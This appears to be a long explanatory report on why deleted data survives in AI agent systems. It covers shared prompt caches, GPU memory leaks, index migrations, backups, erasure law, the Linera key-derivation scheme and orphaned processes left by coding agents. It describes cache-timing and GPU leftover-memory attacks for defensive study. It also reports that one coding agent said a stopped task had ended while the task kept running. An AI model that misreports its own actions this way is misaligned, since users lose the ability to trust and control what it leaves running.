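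Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for caches shared between accounts. One of their accounts sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters. They compared the response times of 250 such repeat requests with those of 250 requests that matched no earlier prompt. They counted a provider as caching only if the chance of so large a difference without caching was below one in 100 million.

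A timing test detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said. The test missed a cache at DeepSeek, so other providers where it detected nothing may have had caches too.

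The seven shared caches were a real weakness, but a stranger would have found it hard to exploit them against Mara. Detection became unreliable with prompts much shorter than about 1,000 tokens, and her sentence about the clinic has only a few words. The stranger would also have to guess everything before that sentence exactly. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional token and because each guess was itself cached, which spoiled later measurements.

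Researchers have had more success under controlled conditions. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, an attack called PromptPeek reconstructs other users' prompts token by token in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models. However, the strength of the leak depends on the length of the shared text, model size, system load and hardware, according to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which proposes a defence.

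Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

Some of the protection disappears when a customer uses a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly, but it found signs of sharing at all three when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated OpenRouter's users as one organisation. At Groq, all the test requests expected to match another user's text did so, compared with only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

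Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, still found signs of cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter models they tested. On one route they also recovered a short secret they had planted, which went further than Gu and colleagues did, although the secret was far simpler than a real message. They estimate that a gateway could keep its customers' private text separate and still share the cache for public instructions, at an extra cost of 1.7% to 2.5%.

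### Data left in graphics processors

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that many GPUs didn't clear part of this memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes how one user of a machine could read another's conversation with a model as it took place.

A GPU runs a long series of short programs, and each can use a small, fast area called local memory. On the affected chips, whatever a program left there stayed until another program overwrote it, so the next program could read it, even if it belonged to a different user. In the demonstration, the victim chatted with a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD graphics card. The attacker's program collected about 181 megabytes of leftover data for each question, including the inputs to the model's final layer.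 Because the model's weights were public, the attacker could repeat that layer's calculation and recover most of the answer.

The listener needed no special privileges, but it had to run on the same GPU at the right time. Deleting the conversation afterwards would not have helped, because the attacker would already have a copy. Mara would have been at risk if she had run the model herself on an affected machine that also had another user or a malicious app on it. Nvidia, whose chips dominated the AI market, and Arm both told the researchers that their GPUs were not affected.

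Apple said its M3 and A17 chips contained fixes for the leak, but the researchers could still reproduce it on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip on 10 January 2024. Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023.

AMD took longer to fix the problem. According to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing fixes in May 2024 and was still planning Windows updates for some older cards in July 2025. In February 2025, it disclosed a related flaw in its Linux drivers that could expose leftover data in the GPU's much larger main memory. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists Linux 6.10 as the first kernel version with a fix.

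AMD's remedy for LeftoverLocals is a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears leftover values before the next program runs. The mode can slow the GPU down and is off by default, so a shared server with fully updated drivers may still leak data until its administrator turns the mode on.

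## Migrations and backups that bring deleted data back

A deleted record that survives in an old copy can also come back into use when developers move an agent's memory to a new index, someone restores a backup, or a machine that was offline during the deletion reconnects.

### Changing the embedding model

Each embedding model arranges meanings in its own way, so a search can't compare a query embedded by a new model with vectors made by an old one. To change models, developers have to embed every stored passage again. If the system must stay available, they typically work in stages:

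1. They create a second index and take a snapshot of the stored passages. A background job, called a backfill, embeds these with the new model and writes them to the second index.
2. Meanwhile, the program adds each new memory to both indexes. Searches still use the old one.
3. The developers copy some records into an evaluation set and use it to compare the two models.
4. They switch searches to the new index.
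5. They keep the old index for a while, so that they can switch back if the new one performs badly.

A deletion has to reach all of these copies. Suppose a company runs Mara's agent, and the agent's memory has three entries about the clinic: her Tuesday appointment, the morning portal check and the lunches she can't make. In the old index their identifiers are 101, 102 and 103. When Mara asks the agent to forget the clinic, the backfill has already written the first two to the new index under new identifiers but hasn't reached the third. The developers have also copied the first into their evaluation set.

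The program searches the old index, finds entries 101 to 103 and sends both indexes a request to delete the entries with those numbers. The old index deletes all three, but the new one has nothing under those numbers. The backfill is still working from the snapshot, so it later reaches the third entry and adds it to the new index.

| Vectors about the clinic | Before the deletion | Just after it | When the backfill finishes |
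|---|---|---|---|
| Old index | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| New index | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 4 |

At first the deletion seems to have worked, because searches still use the old index and find nothing about the clinic. When the developers switch to the new index, all three memories return.

A check on the day of the deletion would miss this. *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest* (Mantelero, 2026) reviews European decisions on erasure and cites one that lets a company prove erasure with a screenshot of a search that finds nothing. In Mara's case the screenshot would be genuine, but the agent would still have the information about the clinic after the switch.

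If Mara makes her request after the switch instead, there are three vectors in each index and one in the evaluation set. A program that deletes only from the index it searches removes three of the seven. If the developers then switch back to the old index, the agent can find the clinic again.

These counts are illustrations. *The Third Copy*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, gives a similar one in which a user's content fills ten vectors. Two have new identifiers after a model upgrade and one is in a separate evaluation index, so the deletion removes only about seven.

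Companies have made the same kind of mistake with ordinary customer records. In a Berlin case that Mantelero cites, a company had separate databases for customer care and shop management. It deactivated the customer's account in the customer care database, but nobody forwarded the erasure request to the people who ran the shop management one.

Developers can avoid these errors by giving each memory the same permanent identifier in every index. They also have to make the backfill check a list of deletions before each write, and apply that list to an index before switching searches to it. The blog post recommends deleting old vectors on a schedule, usually tied to the retention period in the company's privacy notice.

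Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an October 2026 design guide for agent developers, makes the memory service responsible for removing an item from the index, deleting it and any copies derived from it, and verifying the result. If a deletion fails, the service should retry, mark the item as deleted, and escalate the problem.

### Restoring a backup

Restoring a backup can bring back everything deleted since the backup. Suppose Mara runs the agent on her rented server, deletes everything about the clinic on Wednesday, and loses the disk on Friday. If the hosting company restores Tuesday night's copy, the transcript, memory notes, database and scheduled job in `cron/jobs.json` all return. Once the gateway starts, the agent will resume its morning visits to the clinic's portal unless Mara has changed her password there.

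The usual remedy is to keep a list of deletions and apply it again after every restore. Yun (2026), in *How To Delete Personal Data From Backups*, a guide from a compliance software company, says the operator has to keep the list outside the data being restored, since the restore would otherwise replace it with an older version. Yun adds that the written restore procedure must require staff to apply the list before the system goes back into service. Staff who skip this step may never notice, because the restore will still look successful.

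For each deletion, Yun suggests recording only a date and a hashed identifier, which is a code computed from the identifier. This works well when someone closes an account, because one user number covers all their records. It is harder when Mara deletes a single fact, because the list of deletions has to identify every record that contains it.

The list could give the identifiers of the three clinic memories. But last month's backup might also contain a summary that the memory software has since replaced. That summary was no longer in the live store when Mara made her request, so its identifier wouldn't be on the list. A backup from before a migration might use different identifiers.

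The operator could list the topic instead and search the restored data for "cardiology", but then the list would suggest that Mara has a heart complaint. Hashing the word wouldn't help much, because a hash can't find paraphrases and anyone who obtained the list could hash medical terms until one matched.

A lineage record would solve most of this. The list would need only the identifier of Mara's original message, and the operator could use the lineage record in the restored backup to find everything the software had derived from that message by the time the backup was made. Without a lineage record, as in mem0, the operator would have to delete all of Mara's memories to be safe.

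People also restore deleted data on purpose. According to Conformally, a Belgian company was dismissing a managing director, who deleted the data on a work laptop before returning it. The director said the data was private, but the company said some of it was work-related and restored it. The company then refused the director's request to erase the data, and the Belgian data protection authority fined it €7,500.

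### Deletion markers that expire

Databases that keep copies of each record on several machines can bring back deleted data even if no one restores a backup. *Tombstones*, part of the documentation for the open-source database Apache Cassandra, explains this with an example in which three machines each hold a record called A. The third machine is offline when someone deletes the record.

| Stage | If the database simply removes A | If it adds a deletion marker |
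|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | A on all three machines | A on all three machines |
| After the deletion | A on the third machine only | A with a marker on two machines, A alone on the third |
| After the third machine returns and the database repairs the differences | A on all three machines again | A with a marker on all three machines |

Without a record of the deletion, the database can't determine whether someone deleted A or the first two machines never received it, so it copies A back to them. A deletion marker, which Cassandra calls a tombstone, prevents this.

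Deletion markers take up space, so by default they expire after ten days, and Cassandra can then remove them during routine cleanup. If the third machine stays offline for longer than that, the other two may have discarded both the record and its marker by the time it returns. The database then treats the third machine's copy of A as new data and copies it to the other two. Cassandra's documentation calls such a record a zombie.

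IBM reproduced the fault in a test. Its instructions set the markers to expire after five seconds, stop one of three machines, delete a row, and turn off the feature that passes missed changes to a returning machine. When the stopped machine came back, a query returned the deleted row. The other two machines still had their markers, but the markers had expired. A query that reached only those two machines didn't return the row.

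A backup's deletion list can fail in the same way if its entries expire too early. *Data deletion from backups* (2025), an article by the Polish data protection consultancy ODO 24, describes a company that keeps daily backups for ten days and monthly ones for a year. If that company discarded entries from its list after 30 days, restoring an eleven-month-old backup could bring back a record that Mara deleted ten months ago. Each entry has to be kept until no remaining backup contains the record.

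Neither IBM's test nor the Belgian case involved an AI agent. But agents store their memories in ordinary files and databases, so a restore or a returning machine could bring deleted memories back in the same way.

### What the old provider keeps

Exporting memories to a new assistant makes a copy and leaves the originals with the old provider. European law also gives people separate rights to move their data and to have it erased. CNIL's *Sheet n°13* (2020), guidance for software developers from France's data protection authority, recommends a download function for moving data and a deletion function for erasing it.

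If Mara moved from ChatGPT to another assistant, OpenAI would still have her saved memory about the clinic, and the file she exported would be another copy. If she later deleted that memory from the new assistant and then imported the file again, the memory would return.

Deleting an agent from the old service can also take weeks. Google Cloud's Conversational Analytics API lets customers build data agents, which answer questions about a company's data. When a customer deletes one, it becomes unavailable immediately, but Google keeps its name, description and context for 30 days. The customer can't recover the agent during that time but can still see it by requesting a list that includes deleted agents.

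The agent's conversations follow a separate schedule. Google keeps them until the customer deletes them or the whole project, or until they have been inactive for 180 days. Google doesn't list deleting the agent as a trigger. A deleted conversation enters its own 30-day soft-deletion period, and Google finishes erasing it within 63 days of the deletion. If a company deletes only the agent, a conversation could therefore remain in Google's storage for up to 243 days after its last use.

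### What regulators accept for backups

Data protection law applies to a company that runs an agent for Mara, but generally not to Mara when she runs one for herself. European regulators broadly agree that an erasure request covers backups too, but disagree about whether the company can wait for old backups to expire.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), allows some delay in deleting data from backups if the company puts the data "beyond use". This means the company keeps the backup only until a newer one replaces it on an established schedule, and doesn't use the data for anything else. It must also tell the person clearly what will happen to the data in its backups.

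Poland's regulator, UODO, is stricter. It reasons in *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) that keeping a backup is a form of processing, so the GDPR applies to it in full. Article 17's grounds for refusing erasure don't include being unable to remove an individual record from a backup.

| Regulator | Can the data stay until the backup expires? | What the company must do |
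|---|---|---|
| UK (ICO) | Yes, for a limited time | Put the data beyond use and tell the person |
| France (CNIL) | Yes | Ensure that a restore doesn't bring the data back, and tell the person when the backup will expire |
| Denmark | Only if removing it is technically impossible | Keep a register of deletions, without personal data, to apply after a restore |
| Netherlands | Sometimes, for example if the backup is on tape | No specific steps reported |
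| Poland (UODO) | No | Use a backup system that can delete individual records |

The Danish and Dutch positions and the French duty to give an expiry date come from ODO 24's comparison. JD Supra reports that California's rules let businesses delay deletion from archives and backups.

The ICO once treated data that was beyond use as entirely outside data protection law, according to IAPP (2012), a professional association for privacy specialists. The company had to protect the data, not use it in any way that could affect the person, keep other organisations from accessing it, and delete it permanently once it could. The current guidance requires companies to take steps to erase the data from backups, and says only that keeping it there for a while may be unlikely to pose a significant risk.

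The ICO wrote its guidance for backups, but its "beyond use" test is also useful for migrations. An old index that nobody touches might pass the test, but an evaluation set could not, because developers keep it to use it.

ODO 24 objects that the Polish position is unworkable. Editing a backup can damage it, and Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to be able to restore data after an incident. Some backups are also locked against changes for a fixed period to protect them from ransomware. UODO cites a guide from Poland's digital ministry that suggests restoring the backup, deleting the record and making a new backup. ODO 24 cites another guide from the same ministry, for financial technology companies, that lets them keep the record until the whole backup is no longer needed.

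UODO is right that Article 17 has no exception for technical difficulty. However, the article requires erasure "without undue delay", which leaves some room for a backup that expires soon.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, has not settled how the right to erasure applies to backups. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, and says that companies should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. Half of the responding regulators had concerns about deletion from backups, and many companies had no specific procedure for it. The report suggests that the Board could issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

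Cryptographic erasure, with a separate key for each person, could make it easier to satisfy both the strict and the lenient regulators. Deleting a person's key makes their data unreadable in every backup, so no one has to edit the backups.

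## Linera: erasing every derived memory by destroying a key

A separate key for each person doesn't help Mara, who wants to delete one fact and keep the rest. The operator could encrypt each stored item under its own key, but destroying the key to her message about the clinic would leave the model's summary of it readable under a different key. In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues published Linera, a system that computes the key of each derived memory from the keys of the items in the model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying an item's key therefore makes everything derived from that item unreadable too.

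Linera is meant to meet the paper's strict standard for deletion. Under that standard, someone who takes all the storage, backups and current keys after Mara's message is deleted learns nothing about the message or anything derived from it. The standard also covers an attacker who watched the storage all along, as a dishonest backup operator could, provided the keys stayed secret until Mara's deletion request.

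### A tree with removable leaves

Linera needs a large supply of keys and a way to lose exactly one of them. It starts from a single random number, the root, and computes the others with a hash function, which is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. Hashing a number together with a 0 gives its left child, and hashing it together with a 1 gives its right child. Three rounds produce eight leaves:

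```
                      root
            0                       1
      00          01          10          11
   000   001   010   011   100   101   110   111
```

At first the program stores only the root, from which it can compute any leaf. To remove leaf 101, it has to delete every number that leads there, which means the root, 1 and 10. Before deleting the root, it computes and saves 0, 11 and 100, the neighbours of that path. Node 0 gives the four leaves on the left, node 11 gives 110 and 111, and 100 is itself a leaf. The program can therefore compute seven of the eight leaves, but neither it nor a thief can compute 101.

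If the program later removes 011, it replaces node 0 with 00 and 010, and the saved set becomes 00, 010, 11 and 100.

Cryptographers call this a puncturable pseudorandom function. Linera's tree has 32 levels and about four billion leaves. Each removal adds at most 32 saved numbers of 40 bytes each, or 1.3 kilobytes in total. Ratliff, Goh and colleagues had already used such a tree in *HOLEPUNCH* to erase individual files from a disk, but they treated the files as independent.

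### Keys made from other keys

Suppose the tree has only three levels and Mara's agent stores five items. She mentions the clinic in one message and a cancelled lunch in another, and the model writes three memories.

| Item | Leaf | What its key depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Message about the clinic | 101 | Leaf 101 |
| Message about lunch | 010 | Leaf 010 |
| Summary of both messages | 110 | The keys of both messages, and leaf 110 |
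| Profile written from the summary | 001 | The summary's key, and leaf 001 |
| Fact written from the lunch message alone | 111 | The lunch message's key, and leaf 111 |

When Mara asks the agent to forget the clinic, the program removes leaf 101. It can still compute the other four leaves, but the summary's key also requires the clinic message's key, and the profile's key requires the summary's. The summary and profile are therefore unreadable. The lunch message and the fact drawn from it are unaffected.

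In general, the key *k* of an item *o* is

*k*ₒ = *F*(*S*, *t*ₒ) if *o* is a source record, and

*k*ₒ = HKDF(*k*ₚ₁ ‖ … ‖ *k*ₚₘ ‖ *F*(*S*, *t*ₒ); *I*ₒ) if *o* is a derived memory.

*S* is the set of saved numbers, *t*ₒ is the item's position in the tree, and *F* computes the leaf at that position. The parents, p₁ to pₘ, are the items the memory came from. The sign ‖ joins values end to end, *I*ₒ is a label unique to the item, and HKDF is a standard function for turning secret values into a key. Because each derived memory also has its own leaf, Mara can delete a mistaken summary without deleting the messages it summarizes.

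Once the key is destroyed, the program doesn't have to find every copy of the summary, because last night's backup and the free pages of the database contain only the encrypted version. Deleting the rows afterwards just saves space.

Linera also encrypts embeddings in groups. Each group's key depends on the keys of all the items in the group, and Linera decrypts the groups in working memory to search them. After a deletion, it rebuilds the affected groups, and the old versions become unreadable. Unlike epoch key rotation, this method encrypts embeddings before they reach the disk.

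### What counts as a parent

The scheme works only if the program can identify which items went into each memory. Like Ohrimenko's rule for chat messages, Linera's rule counts everything in the context as an input: the new messages, the recent conversation and any older memories the search retrieved. The program needs access only to the prompt, not to the model's internals.

Ameur and colleagues justify the rule by going through the memories in the order the model wrote them. If a memory doesn't descend from Mara's message, neither her message nor any of its descendants was in the context when the model wrote it. Everything in that context was also written without it, so the new memory can't depend on her message. They assume that the source records are independent, which is false if Mara mentions the clinic twice.

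They also tested a narrower rule that counts only the three context items whose embeddings are closest to the new memory. This rule erases less, but a model can copy a detail from an item that the similarity search overlooks.

### Recovering planted secrets

For the main test, the researchers used five of LoCoMo's long conversations. They added 35 canaries, which are messages with details such as a new door code and the invented name of a building manager. For each session, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read the session and three related memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. The researchers saved the model's prompts and outputs and replayed them under each deletion method, so every method had to protect the same texts.

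After a request to forget all 35 canaries, the attacker received every file and the current keys. The attacker could read any record still legible, search the raw bytes of the files, and try to pick out the true sentence from 99 decoys by its vector. A canary also counted as recovered if a legible memory derived from it mentioned its topic. The researchers later repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all ten conversations.

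| Method | Recovered, out of 35 | Items erased | Recovered with the larger model, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| One key per item | 22 | 35 | 67 |
| One key per epoch | 22 | 35 | 67 |
| Linera, parents guessed by similarity | 3 | 56 | 13 |
| Linera, everything in the context counts | 0 | 526 | 0 |

Separate keys dealt with the leftover bytes on the disk but not with the copies the model had made. In 14 of the 22 cases, a derived memory still contained the exact secret in readable form, and in the other eight it revealed only the topic. Guessing the parents by similarity also leaked only topics. That would not be enough for Mara, who wants to hide the topic of her message.

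The larger model copied more often, repeating the exact secret for 60 of the 71 canaries, compared with 14 of 35 for the small one. Llama-3.2-3B, from a different model family, copied 10 of 11 on two of the conversations, and Linera with the full rule again leaked none.

Those zeros were expected, because Ameur and colleagues prove that even an attacker who made 2⁶⁴ guesses would have less than one chance in 2¹⁵⁵ of finding a key, unless the encryption itself failed. The tests mainly show that the program follows the design and that real models copy secrets into their memories.

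The comparison understates what the rival methods can do, because they were used to erase only the message itself, as their designers intended. An operator with a complete lineage record could also destroy the separate key of every derived memory, which should also prevent any leaks. In the first run, that would have taken 526 key removals instead of 35, and a crash partway through could have left some memories readable. Linera needs the lineage record too, but removing one key erases everything derived from a message.

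### How much else disappears

Linera erased 491 derived memories to protect 35 secrets. Most of those memories probably had nothing to do with a secret such as a door code. They were erased because the model's input included the secret, or a summary influenced by it, when it wrote them.

The amount lost depends on how many source turns lie behind each memory, counting those that reached the model through earlier summaries. If that number is *f*, and each turn has a probability *p* of being forgotten, the memory survives only if all *f* turns do. The chance of losing it is therefore

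1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*.

If users delete 1% of turns, a memory written from 3.8 turns, the average when the model read four turns at a time, has about a 4% chance of disappearing. For a memory written from 180 turns, the chance is 84%.

In the larger test, derived memories had an average of 181.5 source turns, yet forgetting 1% of turns erased only 73.0% of them. The main reason is that the number of source turns varies widely. Memories from early sessions have few, while later ones inherit many through summaries. Suppose half the memories had 40 source turns and half had 320, which also averages 180. The expected losses would be 33% and 96%, for an overall loss of about 65%. The longer histories don't offset the shorter ones because extra turns add little to the chance of losing a memory that is already almost certain to be lost.

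When Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory's actual number of turns, it predicted 77.2%. The remaining gap may be due to chance, because the measured figure averages three random selections of turns. Memories share ancestors, so one selection can leave many of them intact. In the selection used to test answers, 831 of 2,229 memories survived, so only 63% were lost.

Real requests are less random than this. Mara's messages about the clinic probably lie close together and share many derived memories, so deleting several may erase few more than deleting one. But in the first run, forgetting just one turn erased an average of 58 derived memories, and a typical conversation had only 193.

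### Short windows and rewriting

The simplest way to limit the loss is to show the model less text at a time. Ameur and colleagues had it extract facts from four turns at a time, without retrieving earlier memories. They also tested rewriting, in which the model rereads what remains of each affected session or window and writes new memories from it.

The table gives the results for the larger model. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words of the agent's answers match those of the correct answers. It covers only questions whose supporting turns survived, since deletion is supposed to make the others unanswerable.

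| | Whole sessions plus earlier memories | Four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average source turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories lost after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories lost after forgetting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after forgetting 1%, then after rewriting | 13.8, then 27.9 | 30.7, then 31.8 |
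| Score after forgetting 10%, then after rewriting | 2.0, then 27.3 | 26.6, then 31.9 |

The model answered better with short windows even before any deletion, probably because it had less text to compress. Rewriting restored the scores in both designs. After 1% of turns were deleted, the model had to reread 169 of 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics card, but with short windows it had to redo only 57 brief passages.

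Short windows have drawbacks that these scores may not capture. In the first two conversations, the four-turn design needed 214 calls to the model instead of 38. A model that never sees earlier memories also can't detect that a new fact replaces an old one. The larger model also copied more secrets from short windows, reproducing 68 of the 71 canaries compared with 60 when it read whole sessions. Short windows therefore make a memory system more useful but leave it more exposed if it deletes only the original messages.

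Keeping the original messages searchable also reduces the loss. In the first run, searching only derived memories found a passage from the right session for 63.2% of questions, and forgetting 1% of turns cut this to 18.9%. When the search also covered the surviving messages, the rate fell only from 79.5% to 70.2%.

Existing memory software isn't designed for short windows. The researchers connected Linera to mem0 with about 140 lines of code. Because mem0 shows its model the last ten messages, forgetting two of six messages left only one of 11 memories. In a longer trial with 60 messages, three of 130 memories remained. Neither trial left any secrets, but mem0 would have had to rewrite nearly all of its memory.

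The encryption itself is fast. With a million stored items, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds when memories came directly from messages. With 100,000 items and memories that also came from other memories, one deletion reached about 13,000 descendants and took 60 milliseconds. Searching was the slowest routine operation, at about a third of a second with a million items.

### What Linera cannot erase

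Destroying a key does not affect information outside the encrypted store. If a company has trained a model on Mara's messages, the model's weights may still contain what she said. Readable copies made before her request also survive, as do the original messages in her messaging app. If she mentioned the clinic in another message, that message and the memories derived from it stay readable until she deletes it too.

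Linera starts with a message already chosen for deletion, so somebody also has to work out which messages the user means. The memory systems in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* often failed before that step because they didn't act on the request.

The lineage graph stays visible because the program needs it to compute keys. A thief could see the date Mara stored an item, its size and how many memories came from it, but not its contents. Hiding the graph would require encrypting it under a key that the program could also destroy selectively, which Ameur and colleagues leave for future work.

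Old copies of the saved numbers are a more practical danger, because the proof applies only if the attacker never obtains the numbers from before the deletion. The prototype writes the new numbers to a temporary file and renames it over the old file, which on a solid-state drive can leave the old numbers in a spare page. If Mara's hosting company copied that file every night, Tuesday's backup would contain the key to everything she deleted on Wednesday.

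Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the set in dedicated security hardware or in a file sealed by such hardware. The hardware would also have to make old versions of the file unreadable. Ratliff and colleagues do this by encrypting their tree under a master key in a tamper-resistant chip and replacing that key whenever someone deletes a file. An old copy of the tree then can't be decrypted, because the chip no longer has the master key for it.

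The tests also left out an agent's own replies. LoCoMo's conversations are between people, and the other trials used only what users wrote. In an ordinary chat, every reply after Mara's message is derived from it, so deleting the message would also erase every memory based on those replies. Writing memories from four-turn windows wouldn't prevent this, because each reply would still be based on the whole earlier conversation.

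To erase less, Ohrimenko mentions following the links for only a few steps or ignoring messages that had little influence on a reply. Either would give up Linera's guarantee. Ohrimenko also proposes showing users everything that would disappear and asking them to confirm, which would be especially useful here because nobody can undo the loss of a key.

### Withdrawing memories without destroying keys

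A program can follow the same lineage record and stop using the affected memories. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012), a paper on tracking data through automated workflows, defines how a deletion spreads through such a record. A result is removed if it loses a required input or all its inputs. A result that could have come from either of two inputs remains if only one is lost. Linera's rule is stricter because it treats every item in the context as required. A summary might still be true without Mara's message, but it could also be repeating what she said.

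This kind of deletion is still uncommon for agents. Ding and colleagues describe an interface that lets users delete a memory they can see but leaves the summaries and embeddings made from that memory in place.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a fuller procedure, which also handles corrections and changes to an agent's tools:

1. The program finds everything derived from the deleted item and takes it all out of use at once.
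2. It works out which memories it could rebuild from the surviving information.
3. It selects the ones that are worth rebuilding, along with any others they depend on.
4. It rebuilds them, tests the new versions, and returns to use only those that pass.

In the third step, the program chooses the set of memories to rebuild that maximises Σ*wᵢxᵢ* − λΣ*cᵢxᵢ*. *xᵢ* is 1 if it rebuilds memory *i* and 0 otherwise, *wᵢ* is the memory's value, *cᵢ* is the resources needed to rebuild it, and λ determines how much those resources matter. The program can select a memory only if it also selects any rebuilt memories it needs.

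After a deletion, correction or tool change, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none. MemoRepair also restored at least 91% as many items as an attempt to rebuild everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But deletions often left too little to rebuild from. After a deletion, only 22.4% of the derived items that seemed repairable were restored on ToolBench, a collection of tasks with software tools, and only 5.1% on MemoryArena, which tests memory over several sessions.

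MemoRepair's result of zero depends on a complete lineage record. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and removing 5% left 61.8% available. One missing link can hide everything beyond it. Linera has the same weakness, because a memory's key doesn't depend on a parent that the program failed to record. This could happen if a tool read Mara's files without going through the memory software. The benchmark *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) also recovered nothing after deletion along a complete record, but it treats that result as an idealised upper bound because records can be incomplete.

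MemoRepair and Linera protect against different threats. MemoRepair keeps deleted information out of the agent's future work, but someone who steals the disk may still be able to read it. ForgetAgent, another system that Ameur and colleagues discuss, deletes across several layers of memory and issues a receipt, but it too depends on the storage system not keeping a readable copy afterwards.

With Linera, an operator can show that the current set of saved numbers doesn't produce the key to the forgotten data. Ameur and colleagues argue that the operator can also show that no such key exists anywhere, but an earlier copy of the set would still produce it, and Linera can't prove that nobody kept such a copy.

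## Processes, schedules and credentials left by stopped coding agents

Destroying an encryption key does not stop a program that is already running. Coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands, start many programs. One request can start a test suite, a web server and a download, and some of these may keep running after the user stops the agent.

### How a child process outlives its parent

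A process is a running program. Each process has a number and a parent, the process that started it. On Linux and macOS, each also belongs to a process group, so that one signal can reach every process in the group.

Suppose Mara asks a coding agent for a script that checks the clinic's portal every minute and saves what it finds. The agent opens a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts two more processes. The system's process table might look like this:

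```
PROCESS  PARENT  GROUP  COMMAND
500      1       500    coding agent
610      500     610    sh -c "python3 portal_check.py | tee check.log"
611      610     610    python3 portal_check.py
612      610     610    tee check.log
```

Process 610 is only a wrapper that waits for the other two, while 611 logs in to the portal. If the agent's stop command ends only 610, its children keep running as orphans, and the operating system gives them a new parent, usually process 1, which has been running since the machine started. The agent had recorded the task only under the number 610, so its task list is empty while the script keeps logging in.

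Pressing Stop in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can leave the agent's command running. The user report *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* reproduces this with `sleep 300`, a command that does nothing for five minutes. The user asked the agent to run it and then pressed Stop. The process, which had been a child of Cursor, kept running as a child of systemd, the usual process 1 on Linux.

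A leftover entry in the process table may instead be a zombie. According to a reply in *Terminal Segmentation Faults Create Zombie Processes*, a zombie is a process whose code has finished but whose entry stays until its parent collects the result. A zombie can't log in anywhere, and a kill command has no effect on it. The table's status column marks zombies with a Z.

### How to stop all of it

A sound stop begins before the command does, because the agent program has to put the command in a group of its own. Otherwise a signal to the group could end the agent too. To stop Mara's script, the program would then take these steps:

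1. It sends the signal TERM to the whole group with `kill -TERM -- -610`, where the minus sign before the number means "group". TERM asks each process to finish, which gives it a chance to save its work.
2. It waits a few seconds.
3. It sends KILL to the same group. No program can catch or ignore this signal.
4. It searches the process table for remaining members of group 610, and for the name of the script in case a process has moved to another group.

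The group keeps its number as long as one member is alive. So if an earlier stop ended only the wrapper, Mara could still reach both orphans by signalling group 610.

In February 2026 the developer lunareed720 (2026) proposed a repair for an agent whose commands kept running after they timed out. The new code starts each command in its own process group and kills the whole group. An accompanying test launches a child process and checks that it has died. The repair sends KILL at once, so a program has no time to save anything. On Windows it uses a command that follows the links from parent to child, which can miss a process whose parent has already exited.

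Group signals can also miss a program that has left its group, as many servers do when they move to the background. A container, which is an isolated environment with its own set of processes, avoids this problem. When its first process ends, the operating system normally kills all the others, whatever group they are in.

Destroying a container doesn't necessarily retire the agent. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that routinely destroys containers to save memory. The container holds the agent's processes, caches and live connections, but a separate controller keeps the agent's history, and the agent's files are in storage that outlasts the container. When the agent's next action is due, the system builds a new container and resumes the agent. An operator who saw the container disappear might conclude that the agent had stopped, when it was waiting for memory.

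### Three coding agents given the same test

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three terminal-based coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, could stop their own background tasks. In October 2026, the researchers ran a fixed version of each agent five times in fresh containers, then inspected the containers' processes.

| Agent and version | What happened at the stop | The process afterwards |
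|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | It reported success and removed the task from its list | Still running, as a child of process 1 |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | It sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session | Ended |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | It could list background processes but had no tool for stopping one | No stop to test |

The process IDs in Gemini CLI's list belonged to wrapper shells, so the list wouldn't have been a safe guide for stopping a process by hand. Codex CLI succeeded because Ctrl-C in a terminal reaches every process in the foreground group. However, a program can ignore Ctrl-C, so Codex CLI's method also requires checking the process table afterwards.

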